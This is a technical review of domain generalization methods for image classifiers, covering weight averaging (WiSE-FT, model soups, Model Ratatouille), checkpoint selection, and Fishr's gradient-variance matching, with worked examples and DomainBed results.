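Lin and colleagues found that WiSE-FT correctly classifies many pictures that both of the models it averages get wrong. They explain this with an example whose classes are dogs, cows and camels. Both models use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other also uses the fur. In training, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. When the test picture shows a brown dog on grass, the first model can mistake the dog for a cow because of the grass, and the second can mistake it for a camel because of the fur. The averaged model can still classify it correctly, because the shape features of both models favour "dog", while each wrong class is favoured by only one model's background or fur features.

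| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Mean of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each model relies on a misleading cue that points to a different wrong class, so averaging their scores halves the score of each wrong class and leaves the score for "dog" unchanged. This requires at least three classes, because with only two, if both models give the wrong class the higher score, it also has the higher mean score.

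To measure how often this happens, Lin and colleagues counted the pictures that both models got wrong and the average got right. They then subtracted the pictures that both models got right and the average got wrong, about 0.5% in every dataset, as an estimate of chance effects. The remaining share was larger than WiSE-FT's whole gain over the better of its two models, which was 1.1 percentage points on ImageNet-R and 2.4 on ImageNet-A.

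#### Counting votes

The paper's theory treats each feature as a vote for one class. In an example with three classes, each model uses two reliable features, which always vote for the correct class, and three misleading cues, which vote correctly in training. No two models share a feature or cue. In the target domain, each cue independently breaks with probability $p$ and then votes for one of the three classes at random.

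A single model is wrong if all three cues vote for the same wrong class, which beats the two reliable votes. If two cues vote for one wrong class and the third votes for the other, there is a tie, which the model gets wrong half the time. Its error is therefore $5p^3/27$. An ensemble of both models has four reliable votes and six cues, so at least four cues must agree on a wrong class before it can fail. Its error is

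$$\frac{2p^5}{81}+\frac{17p^6}{729}.$$

With $p=0.9$, accuracy rises from 86.5% for one model to 97.3% for the ensemble. Simulations by Lin and colleagues gave 86.6% and 97.4%. Their printed proposition gives the single model's error as $p^3/9$, but this would mean an accuracy of 91.9%, which does not match their simulation.

They also built a version of Colored MNIST with ten digit classes and 32 coloured patches per picture. In training, every patch's colour identified the digit. In the test pictures, each patch lost this link with probability 0.8. A single network scored 49.3% on them, an ensemble of two scored 56.0% and an ensemble of 16 scored 64.9%. When all 32 patches had the same colour, leaving only one cue, accuracy stayed at about 27.8% however many networks they combined. A model that used only colour would score 28%, because it would be right on the 20% of pictures with an intact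 cue and on a tenth of the rest.

The patches break independently, which is the most favourable case for dilution. In a sketch, colour, fur texture and background all disappear together, so models that rely on different cues may still fail on the same pictures. The experiment also tested only ensembles, because weight averaging had no suitable pretrained network to start from.

#### Why a weight average might beat an ensemble

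Lin and colleagues' theory offers a reason for weight averages to beat ensembles. It models a network as two layers, one that selects features and one that turns them into class scores. If two models both use a feature, adding their weights doubles it in each layer, so it counts four times, whereas in an ensemble it counts twice. A feature that only one model uses counts once either way.

Suppose two models share one reliable feature, shape, and each has two cues of its own. On a picture of a dog, shape indicates "dog", three of the four unshared cues indicate "cow", and one indicates "camel". The ensemble counts shape twice, so "dog" scores two and "cow" three, and it wrongly predicts "cow". The weight average counts shape four times, so "dog" scores four and it predicts correctly. If the shared feature were misleading, weight averaging would amplify the mistake.

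Weight averaging therefore has an advantage if models share reliable features more often than misleading ones. Lin and colleagues call this a conjecture and offer one indirect test. Averaging the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned CLIP models beat ensembling the two models on the ImageNet variants, but not on pictures of scenes, cars, textures and food. Fine-tuning on ImageNet had probably given the network few reliable features for those pictures.

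#### How this differs from cancelled variance

Lin and colleagues assume unlimited training data, so the differences between their models do not come from sampling noise. All the models are almost perfect on the source domain, and combining them helps only when cues that predicted the label there stop doing so. Under this account, more source data would not remove the benefit on the target domain, and averaging should do little for source accuracy.

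In practice, the two accounts overlap. If chance determines which cues a training run picks up, the resulting disagreement counts as variance in the four-term decomposition. Pictures that both models get wrong and the average gets right don't distinguish between the accounts either, since random errors towards different wrong classes would also produce them. The cue account is clearer that averaging fails when the models share a cue or their cues fail at the same time. However, nobody can easily list the cues a real network uses. For CLIP, the evidence consists of heat maps showing that the two models attend to different parts of a picture.

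#### Overconfidence

Averaging two models balances their predictions properly only if both are about equally confident. Multiplying a model's scores by 5 does not change the class it predicts, but it gives the model more influence in the average. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give the first class a probability of 58%, while 10, 5 and 5 give it 99%. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned CLIP network had an average confidence above 70% but an accuracy of only 37%.

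Lin and colleagues' remedy, balanced averaging (BANG), makes the fine-tuned model less confident before averaging it with the pretrained one. It uses Mixup, label smoothing (training towards a probability of, say, 90% for the correct class instead of 100%) or both. The averaged model's mean accuracy under shift rose from 63.0% to 63.9% with label smoothing, 64.7% with Mixup and 64.9% with both. Mixup also improved the fine-tuned model on its own, from 53.8% to 56.8%, so lower confidence may not explain the whole gain.

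To isolate the effect of confidence, Lin and colleagues reduced the fine-tuned model's share in the average without retraining it, which raised accuracy to 64.1%. However, this is the same as choosing a smaller $\lambda$ in WiSE-FT, and they chose $\lambda$ separately for each shifted test set. A smaller $\lambda$ also moves the weights closer to the pretrained network, so the improvement could come from keeping more of what it learned in pretraining.

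### Retained pretraining

Fine-tuning can damage general features that the new task does not need, and averaging may limit the damage by keeping the weights closer to their starting point. WiSE-FT does this directly, but so does a soup. If $M$ fine-tuned models each lie at distance $r$ from the pretrained weights, with an angle $\varphi$ between any two of their updates, their average lies at distance

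$$r\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\cos\varphi}{M}} .$$

If 20 models each lie a distance $r$ from their shared initial weights, their average lies $0.72r$ from those weights when the angle between each pair of models' displacements is 60 degrees, and $0.22r$ when it is 90 degrees. An average along a single run also tends to lie closer to the initial weights than the run's final weights do, especially if averaging starts early. This fits Arpit and colleagues' finding that starting early worked best.

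#### Stronger pretrained networks

The strongest support comes from networks that already do well on the target before fine-tuning. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) compares methods that start from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, including on the PACS domains.

| Method | Mean of the four domains | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP without fine-tuning | 97.0% | 91.6% |
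| ERM | 85.2% | 74.0% |
| SWAD | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| Model parameter averaging | 94.3% | 87.1% |
| MIRO | 96.4% | 92.2% |
| MIRO with model parameter averaging | 97.2% | 92.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 11.8 points, and parameter averaging recovered most of that drop. MIRO trains the network to keep its features close to the pretrained ones. Averaging added only 0.8 points when combined with MIRO, compared with 9.1 when combined with ERM. MIRO left less room for improvement, but averaging also removed a smaller share of the remaining errors, 22% instead of 61%. Much of averaging's benefit here seems to come from protecting pretrained features.

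The large gain over ERM thus remains with a stronger network, but it is no longer evidence that averaging helps the network learn something new about the target. Arpit and colleagues' results are consistent with this interpretation, since their moving average gained more over ERM when the network was pretrained on more images.

#### Target domains in the pretraining data

A domain that is missing from fine-tuning may still be present in pretraining. Earlier work removed near-copies of test pictures from CLIP's training data, but not different pictures in the same style, and found that CLIP still did well. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) uses a trained classifier to separate natural photographs from renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and builds training sets that each contain only one kind. It concludes that CLIP's success on renditions came from seeing renditions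 in training.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that CLIP can generalise weakly to new domains, but does worse than a model that has seen the same classes in the test domain. So when averaging improves a CLIP model's accuracy on sketches, part of the gain probably comes from recovering what the model learned about sketches in pretraining.

This matters less for the usual DomainBed network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Even so, the moving average of Arpit and colleagues cut errors on PACS photographs by more than half, from 5.2% to 2.4%, but cut errors on sketches by only 18%. Retaining photographic features from pretraining would produce this pattern. However, their ERM runs were weak on photographs, and against the published ERM error of 2.8% the gain there is only 0.4 percentage points.

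#### Model Ratatouille

Model Ratatouille provides a different test. It fine-tunes most of its 20 models on other DomainBed datasets before the main task, which gives them more varied features but could also cause them to lose general ones. Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues compared the best single run, chosen on source data, with the average of all 20.

| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Mean of five datasets |
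|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best run, ordinary fine-tuning | 85.9% | 69.4% | 50.4% | 65.6% |
| Best run, with the extra stage | 89.0% | 69.9% | 46.7% | 65.6% |
| Average of 20, ordinary fine-tuning | 88.7% | 72.1% | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| Average of 20, with the extra stage | 89.5% | 73.1% | 51.8% | 68.1% |

For single models, the extra stage helped on PACS but hurt on TerraIncognita, whose wildlife pictures are unlike those in the other datasets. With averaging, it no longer hurt on TerraIncognita. Longer training does not explain the improvement from the extra stage, since on OfficeHome's art domain an ordinary soup remained worse than Model Ratatouille however long its models were trained.

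Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues also tried to preserve general knowledge directly by using a moving average of the weights during the extra stage. This raised the best single run from 65.6% to 66.1%, but raised the 20-model average only from 68.1% to 68.2%. Averaging the final models may already retain most of the general knowledge that this step protects, or the gain from averaging 20 models may come mainly from their variety.

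#### Closer is not always better

Distance from the pretrained weights cannot be all that matters. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues deleted the weakest directions from the updates of CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. This moved the weights closer to their pretrained values, yet accuracy fell both on ImageNet and under distribution shift, even when the remaining directions held 95% of the update's squared size. On smaller tasks, such as recognising digits or cars, deleting the weakest directions did little harm. What the network keeps also seems to depend on which directions the average shrinks.

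Retaining pretrained features also cannot explain gains in networks that were not pretrained. Izmailov and colleagues improved networks on CIFAR-100 by averaging weights along a training run, without relying on a pretrained model.

### Steadier checkpoints

Averaging may also help researchers choose a better checkpoint. Arpit and colleagues found that target accuracy can swing widely during a run while source accuracy stays stable. The checkpoint with the best source accuracy may therefore have high or low target accuracy, and researchers cannot determine which from source validation.

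They measured this with the rank correlation between source and target accuracy across the checkpoints of each run. The table gives the mean across the target domains in each dataset.

| Dataset | Ordinary weights | Moving average | Targets where the correlation fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.22 | 0.32 | photographs, from 0.09 to −0.38 |
| VLCS | 0.24 | 0.22 | Caltech101, from 0.21 to 0.16; LabelMe, from 0.30 to 0.02 |
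| OfficeHome | 0.35 | 0.80 | none |
| TerraIncognita | 0.17 | 0.73 | none |
| DomainNet | 0.84 | 1.00 | none |

The correlation rose for 19 of the 22 targets. On PACS photographs it became negative, so checkpoints that did better on the sources tended to do worse on the target.

Source and target accuracy can be highly correlated even when choosing a checkpoint by validation is no better than taking the last one. If both accuracies rise throughout a run, the correlation is 1, but the last checkpoint would work just as well. This may explain the perfect correlation on DomainNet.

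Across independent runs on PACS and TerraIncognita, source accuracy predicted target accuracy poorly, with or without weight averaging. Arpit and colleagues therefore combined the runs instead of choosing one. Their ensemble of averages takes a moving average of the weights in each of six runs, then averages the predictions of the six resulting networks. The table gives mean accuracy over the five DomainBed datasets.

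| Method | ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | ResNeXt-50, pretrained on a billion images | RegNetY-16GF, pretrained on 3.6 billion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.0% | 67.7% | 70.6% |
| Ensemble of six ordinary models | 66.8% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| One moving average | 66.5% | 71.6% | 75.6% |
| Ensemble of six moving averages | 68.0% | 72.7% | 76.6% |

Averaging weights within a run and ensembling models across runs each add something the other doesn't. Arpit and colleagues point out that a moving average of thousands of sets of weights does only about as well as an ensemble of six models. This fits the earlier evidence that checkpoints from one run are very similar.

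With more pretraining, a single moving-average model overtook the ensemble of ordinary models. This could be because averaging the weights retains more of the pretraining, while an ensemble leaves each model's weights where fine-tuning put them. But the third network is also larger than the other two, so pretraining is not the only difference between them.

Choosing a better checkpoint probably accounts for little of the gain on its own. When Liu and colleagues chose a single checkpoint more carefully, target accuracy barely changed, and in Izmailov and colleagues' CIFAR-100 run, the weight-averaged model was far more accurate than the checkpoints it came from.

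### Observations that would separate the explanations

For WiSE-FT, retained pretraining and diluted cues can be distinguished by which pictures the averaged model gets right. Retention can preserve the pretrained model's correct answers, but it has no obvious way to correct pictures that both the pretrained and fine-tuned models get wrong. Lin and colleagues found that, averaged over the five shifted sets, the pretrained model and WiSE-FT were right and the fine-tuned model was wrong on 10.6% of pictures. This exceeds WiSE-FT's gain of 9.2 points over the fine-tuned model, so retention is enough to explain why WiSE-FT beats fine-tuning. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, however, WiSE-FT's advantage over the better of the two models comes from pictures that both got wrong.

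If the averaged network did no better on the target domain than the best unaveraged checkpoint from the same run, chosen using target labels, checkpoint choice would be the main cause of the gain from averaging. The labels would be used only to explain the gain, not to train or select a model for use.

Training on more source data should help separate the effects of diluted cues and cancelled sampling noise. As the training set grows, sampling noise should shrink, and so should the gain from cancelling it, but any gain from diluting cues should remain as long as different runs still pick up different cues. Another test would be to change the coloured-patch experiment so that the patches stop matching the label together. If dilution is responsible, combining models should then no longer help, even though each model still uses different patches.

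Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues added a model to their soup only if its update pointed in a similar direction to those of the models already included, and the result performed about as well as the greedy soup. This counts somewhat against explanations that depend on variety among the averaged models, although models with similar updates can still make different mistakes.

To test retention in a soup, a researcher could move one fine-tuned model back toward the pretrained weights until it is as far from them as the soup is. If the two then had the same accuracy on the target, the other models in the soup would have helped only by shortening that distance. MonoSoup comes close to this test because it only shrinks one model's update, but it does not match the soup's distance. Starting from the CLIP model with the best ImageNet accuracy, it gained much less under distribution shift than the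 uniform soup.

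## Fishr: matching curvature across domains

Unlike weight averaging and SAM, which pool the training images, Fishr compares the source domains with one another, so it needs domain labels. Its penalty is designed to measure how much the curvature of the loss differs between domains. The penalty is zero when all the source domains are equally sharp, so Fishr does not seek flat minima. For example, two domains that both have a curvature of 10 incur no penalty, but domains with curvatures of 0.4 and 10 do.

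Fishr builds on methods that compare gradients. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) introduced Fish, which trains a network so that the domains' average gradients point in similar directions. Fishr (Ramé and colleagues, 2022) compares the variance of the gradients instead. Its name combines Fish with Fisher information, a statistical quantity closely related to curvature.

### The algorithm

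Every training picture has its own gradient. Ordinary training needs only the mean of these gradients. Fishr also computes how much they vary within each domain. If $g_e^i$ is the gradient for picture $i$ in domain $e$, and $\bar g_e$ is the mean over the domain's $n_e$ pictures, the variance is

$$v_e=\frac{1}{n_e-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}(g_e^i-\bar g_e)^2 ,$$

calculated separately for each weight. The penalty is the squared distance of each domain's variance from the mean variance $\bar v$, averaged over the $E$ source domains:

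$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{Fishr}}=\frac1E\sum_{e}\|v_e-\bar v\|^2 .$$

Training minimises the ordinary loss plus $c$ times this penalty, where $c$ sets its strength.

Suppose a model has one weight and two training domains, photographs and cartoons, with two pictures in each. The gradients are −1 and 1 for the photographs, and −3 and 3 for the cartoons. Both means are zero, so comparing mean gradients shows no difference between the domains. The variances are 2 and 18, each 8 away from their mean. The Fishr penalty is the average of the squared distances, which is 64. If the photographs also had gradients of −3 and 3, the penalty would be zero.

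On DomainBed, each training iteration has five steps:

1. Take a batch of pictures from every source domain and compute the ordinary loss.
2. Compute each picture's gradient for the weights in the last layer, and the variance of these gradients within each domain.
3. Update a running average of each domain's variance, $\bar v_e\leftarrow\gamma\bar v_e+(1-\gamma)v_e$, because a single batch gives a noisy estimate.
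4. Once the warm-up period is over, compute the penalty from the running averages and add it to the loss.
5. Update all the weights in the network.

The warm-up lets the network learn useful features before the penalty restricts them. Ramé and colleagues draw its length at random from anywhere in the 5,000 training iterations, $\gamma$ from 0.90 to 0.99, and $c$ from 10 to 10,000. Raising the upper limit of $c$ to 100,000 barely changed the average result.

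### Why only the last layer

A ResNet-50 has 23 million weights, so storing a separate gradient for every picture in a batch with 32 pictures from each of three domains would mean keeping about 2.2 billion numbers in memory. On PACS, the last layer has only 14,343 weights, and Ramé and colleagues report that restricting the penalty to this layer added 0.2% to memory use and 2.7% to training time. The penalty still affects the earlier layers, because the last layer's gradients depend on the features those layers produce.

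Comparing gradients only in the last layer may have another benefit, because sketches and photographs have very different pixels and the early layers may need to process them differently. Ramé and colleagues could not test this with Fishr on a ResNet-50, so they used IGA, a method that penalises differences between the domains' mean gradients. On OfficeHome, IGA scored 56.9% when it compared gradients across the whole network and 67.2% when it compared only the last layer's.

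### The inconsistency score

The theoretical case for Fishr starts from a score introduced in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020). That paper argues that averaging gradients can produce a patchwork of separate solutions for different domains. The score looks for changes to the weights that one domain tolerates and another does not. For trained weights $\theta^*$ and domain losses $\mathcal R_A$ and $\mathcal R_B$, it is

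$$\mathcal I^{\epsilon}(\theta^*)=\max_{A,B}\ \max_{\theta\in N_A^{\epsilon}}\ |\mathcal R_B(\theta)-\mathcal R_A(\theta^*)| .$$

The set $N_A^\epsilon$ contains all the weights that can be reached from $\theta^*$ along a path where the loss in domain A stays within $\epsilon$ of its starting value. A high score means that some weights in this set are nearly as good as $\theta^*$ for A but much worse for B.

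Ramé and colleagues expand both losses to second order around $\theta^*$. They assume that $\theta^*$ is a minimum in every source domain, so the gradient terms vanish, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. For small $\epsilon$ the score becomes

$$\max_{A,B}\Big(\mathcal R_B(\theta^*)-\mathcal R_A(\theta^*)+\max_{\frac12\Delta^\top H_A\Delta\le\epsilon}\tfrac12\Delta^\top H_B\Delta\Big),$$

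where $\Delta$ is the change in the weights and $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the domains' Hessians. The score is therefore low when the domains have similar losses and similar curvature.

With one weight, the curvature term is easy to calculate. Moving a distance $d$ raises the loss in A by $\tfrac12\lambda_A d^2$, where $\lambda_A$ is A's curvature. A rise of $\epsilon$ thus allows $d^2=2\epsilon/\lambda_A$, and the loss in B then rises by

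$$\tfrac12\lambda_B d^2=\epsilon\,\frac{\lambda_B}{\lambda_A}.$$

If $\epsilon=0.01$, $\lambda_A=0.4$ and $\lambda_B=10$, the weight can move by about 0.22, which raises the loss in B by 0.25. With many weights and diagonal Hessians, the largest possible rise in B's loss is $\epsilon\times\max_i(\lambda_i^B/\lambda_i^A)$, which is determined by the direction where B's curvature is largest relative to A's.

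The rise in B's loss depends only on the ratio of the two curvatures, so it is 0.01 whether both are 0.4 or both are 10. Flattening the minimum in A alone makes the score worse. With $\lambda_A=0.04$, the loss in B rises by 2.5. Dinh and colleagues' objection to flatness measures also doesn't apply to the ratio, because rescaling a weight multiplies its curvature by the same factor in both domains.

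AND-mask, the method proposed alongside the score, updates a weight only when the domains' gradients agree on the direction. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* says the method is unlikely to be practical for all applications. AND-mask averaged 67.5% on DomainBed with target-domain validation, 1.2 points below ERM.

### From gradient variance to curvature

Computing Hessians during training is expensive, so Fishr uses gradient variance as a substitute. The argument for this has three steps.

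The Hessian is close to the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher information for a picture is the average of the squared gradient over the possible labels, with each label weighted by the probability the network gives it. For the bias (the constant term) of a two-class classifier that gives one class a probability of $p$, this average is $p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$, which is exactly the curvature.

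The next step replaces the randomly drawn labels with the real ones, which gives the empirical Fisher information. Ramé and colleagues concede that theory does not fully justify this replacement, because it requires strong assumptions, particularly that the network's predicted probabilities match the real label frequencies. They accept the weaker guarantee to save computation.

The empirical Fisher information is the mean squared gradient, which equals the gradient variance (up to a constant) wherever the mean gradient is zero. Fishr keeps only the diagonal entries of the matrix, one per weight. The full matrix for the last layer on DomainNet would have about 500 billion entries. On Colored MNIST, the full last-layer matrix fits in memory, and using it gave 69.1% accuracy on the target domain, compared with 69.5% for the diagonal.

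Colored MNIST also shows why replacing the labels matters. If a classifier uses only colour and gives the matching label a probability of 85%, the average over the two source domains, then the curvature of the loss with respect to the bias is $0.85\times0.15=0.1275$ in both domains. The gradient for the bias is the prediction minus the label, so its variance depends on how often colour predicts the label correctly in each domain.

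| Classifier | Domain | Curvature for the bias | Gradient variance for the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | colour agrees 90% of the time | 0.1275 | 0.0925 |
| Colour only | colour agrees 80% of the time | 0.1275 | 0.1625 |
| Shape only | either source domain | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

The colour classifier's last layer has the same curvature in both domains, so matching the true curvature would not rule the classifier out. Fishr does penalise it, because Fishr's approximation to the curvature is inaccurate in this case. The approximation uses gradients, which depend on the labels and therefore differ between the domains, since colour is less reliable in one than in the other.

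Ramé and colleagues support the approximation by measuring the cosine similarity between Hessian diagonals and gradient variances in a network trained with ERM on Colored MNIST. The similarity was above 0.9999 in the last layer and above 0.996 in the whole network. But cosine similarity compares the pattern of values across weights and ignores their overall size, which is all that differs between the domains in the colour example.

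The algorithm also departs from the theory by penalising absolute differences in gradient variance, whereas the inconsistency score depends on ratios of curvature. If the features become ten times smaller and the last layer's weights ten times larger, the network's predictions stay the same. The gradient variances for those weights fall by a factor of 100 and their part of the penalty by a factor of 10,000, although the ratio between the domains is unchanged. This rescaling does not affect the bias terms, so they limit how far it can lower the penalty.

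### Results on Colored MNIST

Ramé and colleagues first tested Fishr on Colored MNIST, using a small network and settings tuned for an earlier method, IRM. They replaced IRM's penalty with Fishr's and kept everything else, including a jump in the penalty's strength to about 91,000 at epoch 190. A classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy.

| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy with grey digits |
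|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.0% | 71.0% |
| IRM | 71.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% | 68.6% |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Fishr, last layer | 71.0% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Fishr, all layers except the last | 65.6% | 73.8% | 70.0% |

The ERM network scored 71.0% when the digits were grey, so it had learned to recognise shapes but gave colour more weight. Fishr mainly stopped the network from using colour.

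The penalty also changed the loss landscape as intended. Fishr reduced the squared distance between the two domains' Hessian diagonals from 0.29 under ERM to 0.00027, and the squared difference between their losses from 0.01 to 0.0000038. The Hessians stayed fairly large under Fishr, so its solutions were not flat. ERM ended at a flat minimum but got 86% of the target images wrong, so in this case the flatter solution was much worse under correlation shift.

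The experiment does not show that matched curvature caused the improvement. V-REx, which penalises only differences between the domains' losses, reached 67.2%, or 93% of the way from ERM's score to Fishr's. The two penalties overlap, since the Fishr penalty for the bias compares the domains' mean squared errors. For the colour classifier in the example, that part of the penalty is $0.035^2$, or about 0.0012. Multiplied by 91,000, it is about 110, far more than the 0.14 by which colour lowers the ordinary loss compared with shape.

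Removing the label noise makes shape a perfect cue. ERM then scored 91.8% on the target and IRM scored 82.2%, while V-REx and last-layer Fishr both scored 95.3%. Fishr therefore does not depend on noisy labels, but V-REx matched it without comparing gradients.

### Results on DomainBed

Fishr's headline result, with target-domain validation, is an average of 70.8% over DomainBed's seven datasets, against 68.7% for ERM and 69.2% for CORAL.

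| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | Fishr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 57.8% | 58.6% | 68.8% |
| Rotated MNIST | 97.8% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| VLCS | 77.6% | 77.7% | 78.2% |
| PACS | 86.7% | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| OfficeHome | 66.4% | 68.4% | 68.2% |
| TerraIncognita | 53.0% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| DomainNet | 41.3% | 41.8% | 41.8% |
| Average | 68.7% | 69.2% | 70.8% |
| Average without Colored MNIST | 70.5% | 71.0% | 71.1% |

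Without Colored MNIST, Fishr's lead over CORAL shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.1. Most of the lead therefore comes from this one synthetic dataset, specifically from the one target domain where the correlation between colour and label reverses. Accuracy on that domain rose from 28.7% with ERM to 58.9% with Fishr, with a standard error of 3.7 points.

Fishr beat ERM on all five real datasets, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Ramé and colleagues emphasise this consistency, and it is better evidence for the method than the overall average. Its 0.1-point lead over CORAL means very little, because *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* reran ERM and CORAL on PACS and VLCS and got scores 1.4 to 3.3 points below the published ones.

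With source-domain validation, Fishr averaged 67.1% accuracy, between ERM at 66.6% and CORAL at 67.5%. On the reversed target of Colored MNIST, where this validation favours models that rely on colour, Fishr scored 10.1%, no better than ERM. On the five real datasets alone, it gained 0.7 points over ERM. SWAD, which doesn't use domain labels, gained 2.7 points under the same kind of validation.

Ramé and colleagues defend target-domain validation by arguing that anyone deploying a classifier would label at least a few pictures to check it. They also point out that the right penalty strength depends on the target. A weak penalty is best if a cue that varies between the sources is still useful in the target, and a strong one is best if the cue is harmful. Target-domain validation is reasonable for a user who has such pictures, but it means that Fishr's success on Colored MNIST relies on information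 about the target as well as on the source domain labels.

#### Which parts of the method matter

Fishr needs the running average on Colored MNIST. Without it, Fishr's score with target-domain validation fell from 68.8% to 59.8%, only 2.0 points above ERM. V-REx reached 68.6% when it was given a running average too, so a large part of Fishr's lead over the published V-REx score of 67.0% came from the running average. Ramé and colleagues suspect that small batches are too noisy to reveal a slight difference in how reliable a cue is.

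On OfficeHome, Fishr scored 67.5% without the running average and 68.2% with it, while V-REx scored 65.7% and 65.5%. Matching losses alone therefore does not reproduce Fishr's gain on OfficeHome. The warm-up made little difference on either dataset.

For a comparison with mean gradients, Ramé and colleagues gave IGA the same three features: last layer only, warm-up and running average.

| Quantity matched | Colored MNIST | OfficeHome |
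|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ERM) | 57.8% | 66.4% |
| Mean gradients (IGA) | 65.2% | 67.2% |
| Gradient variances (Fishr) | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| Both | 70.7% | 68.3% |

Matching gradient variances worked better than matching gradient means, though adding the means still helped on Colored MNIST. IGA's penalty, which matches the means, also depends on curvature. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) expands it around a point where the gradients vanish in every domain, and the leading term depends on the differences between the domains' Hessians. With one weight and two domains of curvature 0.4 and 10, the mean gradients at distance $z$ from a shared minimum are $0.4z$ and $10z$. Their difference of $9.6z$ allows IGA to penalise the mismatch early in training, but it shrinks to zero as the weight reaches the minimum.

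### Later tests and alternatives

*Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reran Fishr with a small vision transformer on five DomainBed datasets, again with target-domain validation. Fishr averaged 71.2% accuracy, ERM 69.2% and CORAL 68.7%. As in the original results, Colored MNIST accounts for about three quarters of Fishr's lead over ERM. On the other four datasets, the lead averages 0.7 points, with a small gain on each.

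On PACS, Chen and colleagues measured 14.1 gigabytes of memory for Fishr and 6.9 for ERM, and each training step took nearly twice as long with Fishr. They therefore did not find the low computational overhead reported for the method. They warn that running times depend on the state of the hardware, but this does not explain the doubled memory use.

They also trained linear classifiers on fixed features for three datasets with misleading cues, such as Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird. Before training, they processed the features so that one classifier could be optimal in every domain. Results were mixed on the worst-performing group of examples, where such cues reduce accuracy the most.

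| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA (faces) | MultiNLI (sentence pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.6% | 72.2% | 68.8% |
| Fishr | 86.1% | 69.6% | 71.6% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 86.2% | 74.2% | 69.7% |

On CelebA, Fishr also lowered average accuracy, from 78.8% to 74.0%. Domain labels can therefore help against real misleading cues, but Fishr is not reliably better than ignoring the labels.

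The recent paper *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* reports that Fishr beats ERM in all four PACS domains, by 1.2 to 2.4 points. The gain is about as large on photographs (1.8 points) as on sketches (1.4). The paper's Fishr averages for TerraIncognita and DomainNet are identical to those from 2022, so they may not come from new runs.

#### Matching the Hessian more directly

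Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, criticise the inconsistency score as a heuristic that is valid only under restrictive assumptions, such as diagonal Hessians. They use a transfer measure instead: among classifiers that are nearly optimal on the source, how much further from optimal can one be on the target? If both domains have the same best last layer, and the classifiers considered lie within a distance $\delta$ of it, the measure is at most about

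$$\tfrac12\delta^2\|H_T-H_S\| ,$$

where $H_S$ and $H_T$ are the source and target Hessians. For curvatures of 0.4 and 10 and $\delta=0.5$, this is 1.2.

This bound needs the target's Hessian, which is not available in training. Chen and colleagues avoid this requirement by assuming that the target is a mixture of the source domains, so its curvature must lie between theirs. They acknowledge that the assumption may not hold in practice. It fails for sketches when the sources are photographs, paintings and cartoons. It also fails for the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, because mixing domains with 90% and 80% agreement cannot produce one with 10%. The theory therefore supports matching curvature when the target resembles a blend of the sources, but does little to justify it in the harder cases on which researchers test Fishr.

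Hemati and colleagues also worked out which quantities each method matches in the last layer, and found that Fishr matches the loss and the loss weighted by the features, but not the combinations of predictions and features that make up the exact Hessian. The colour classifier in the earlier example illustrates the difference.

Their alternative uses Hutchinson's method to estimate the Hessian's diagonal. It multiplies the Hessian by a random list of +1s and −1s, multiplies the result by the same list entry by entry, and averages over 100 such lists. They match these estimates and the mean gradients across domains. On Colored MNIST with IRM's settings, this reached 74.0% on the target, compared with 69.5% for last-layer Fishr, but took about two and a half times as long to train. In a harder version, where 95% of each source domain's images come from one class, it scored 47.7%, compared with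 35.5% for Fishr and 16.7% for ERM. Changes in class proportions can evidently undo much of Fishr's benefit.

On real images, Hemati and colleagues selected models by holding out each source domain in turn, which needs no target labels. Over VLCS, PACS and OfficeHome, Fishr averaged 77.1%, against 75.3% for ERM, 76.6% for CORAL and 77.5% for the Hutchinson method. This is some of the better evidence for Fishr, although the ERM and CORAL scores come from the original DomainBed experiments.

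They tested their method with each penalty removed, using PACS sketches as the target. Accuracy was 81.4% with both penalties, 79.4% with only the Hessian penalty and 77.0% with only the gradient penalty. Chen and colleagues' method also matches gradients and Hessians, but uses exact formulas for the last layer instead of random estimates. It averaged 71.5% in their DomainBed tests, only 0.3 points above Fishr, so a more accurate Hessian brought little improvement there.

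Other successors change how training uses gradients. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* combines the updates from separate domains while keeping the result close to the ordinary ERM update, which avoids second derivatives. It argues that existing gradient methods make training fluctuate between domains, but its measurements of gradient angles show this only for Fish. It also describes Fishr as minimising the distance between the domains' gradients, but that is IGA's objective. *DSP-Reg* (2026) uses Fisher information for individual weights, estimated from the size of their gradients, to measure how much each weight's uncertainty contributes to uncertainty in the network's output.

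## Whether the gains depend on which domains share information

Weight averaging and ordinary SAM do not need domain labels, whereas Fishr and CORAL do. A method that does not use the labels can still depend on the domains, because the source data determine which cues every run learns.

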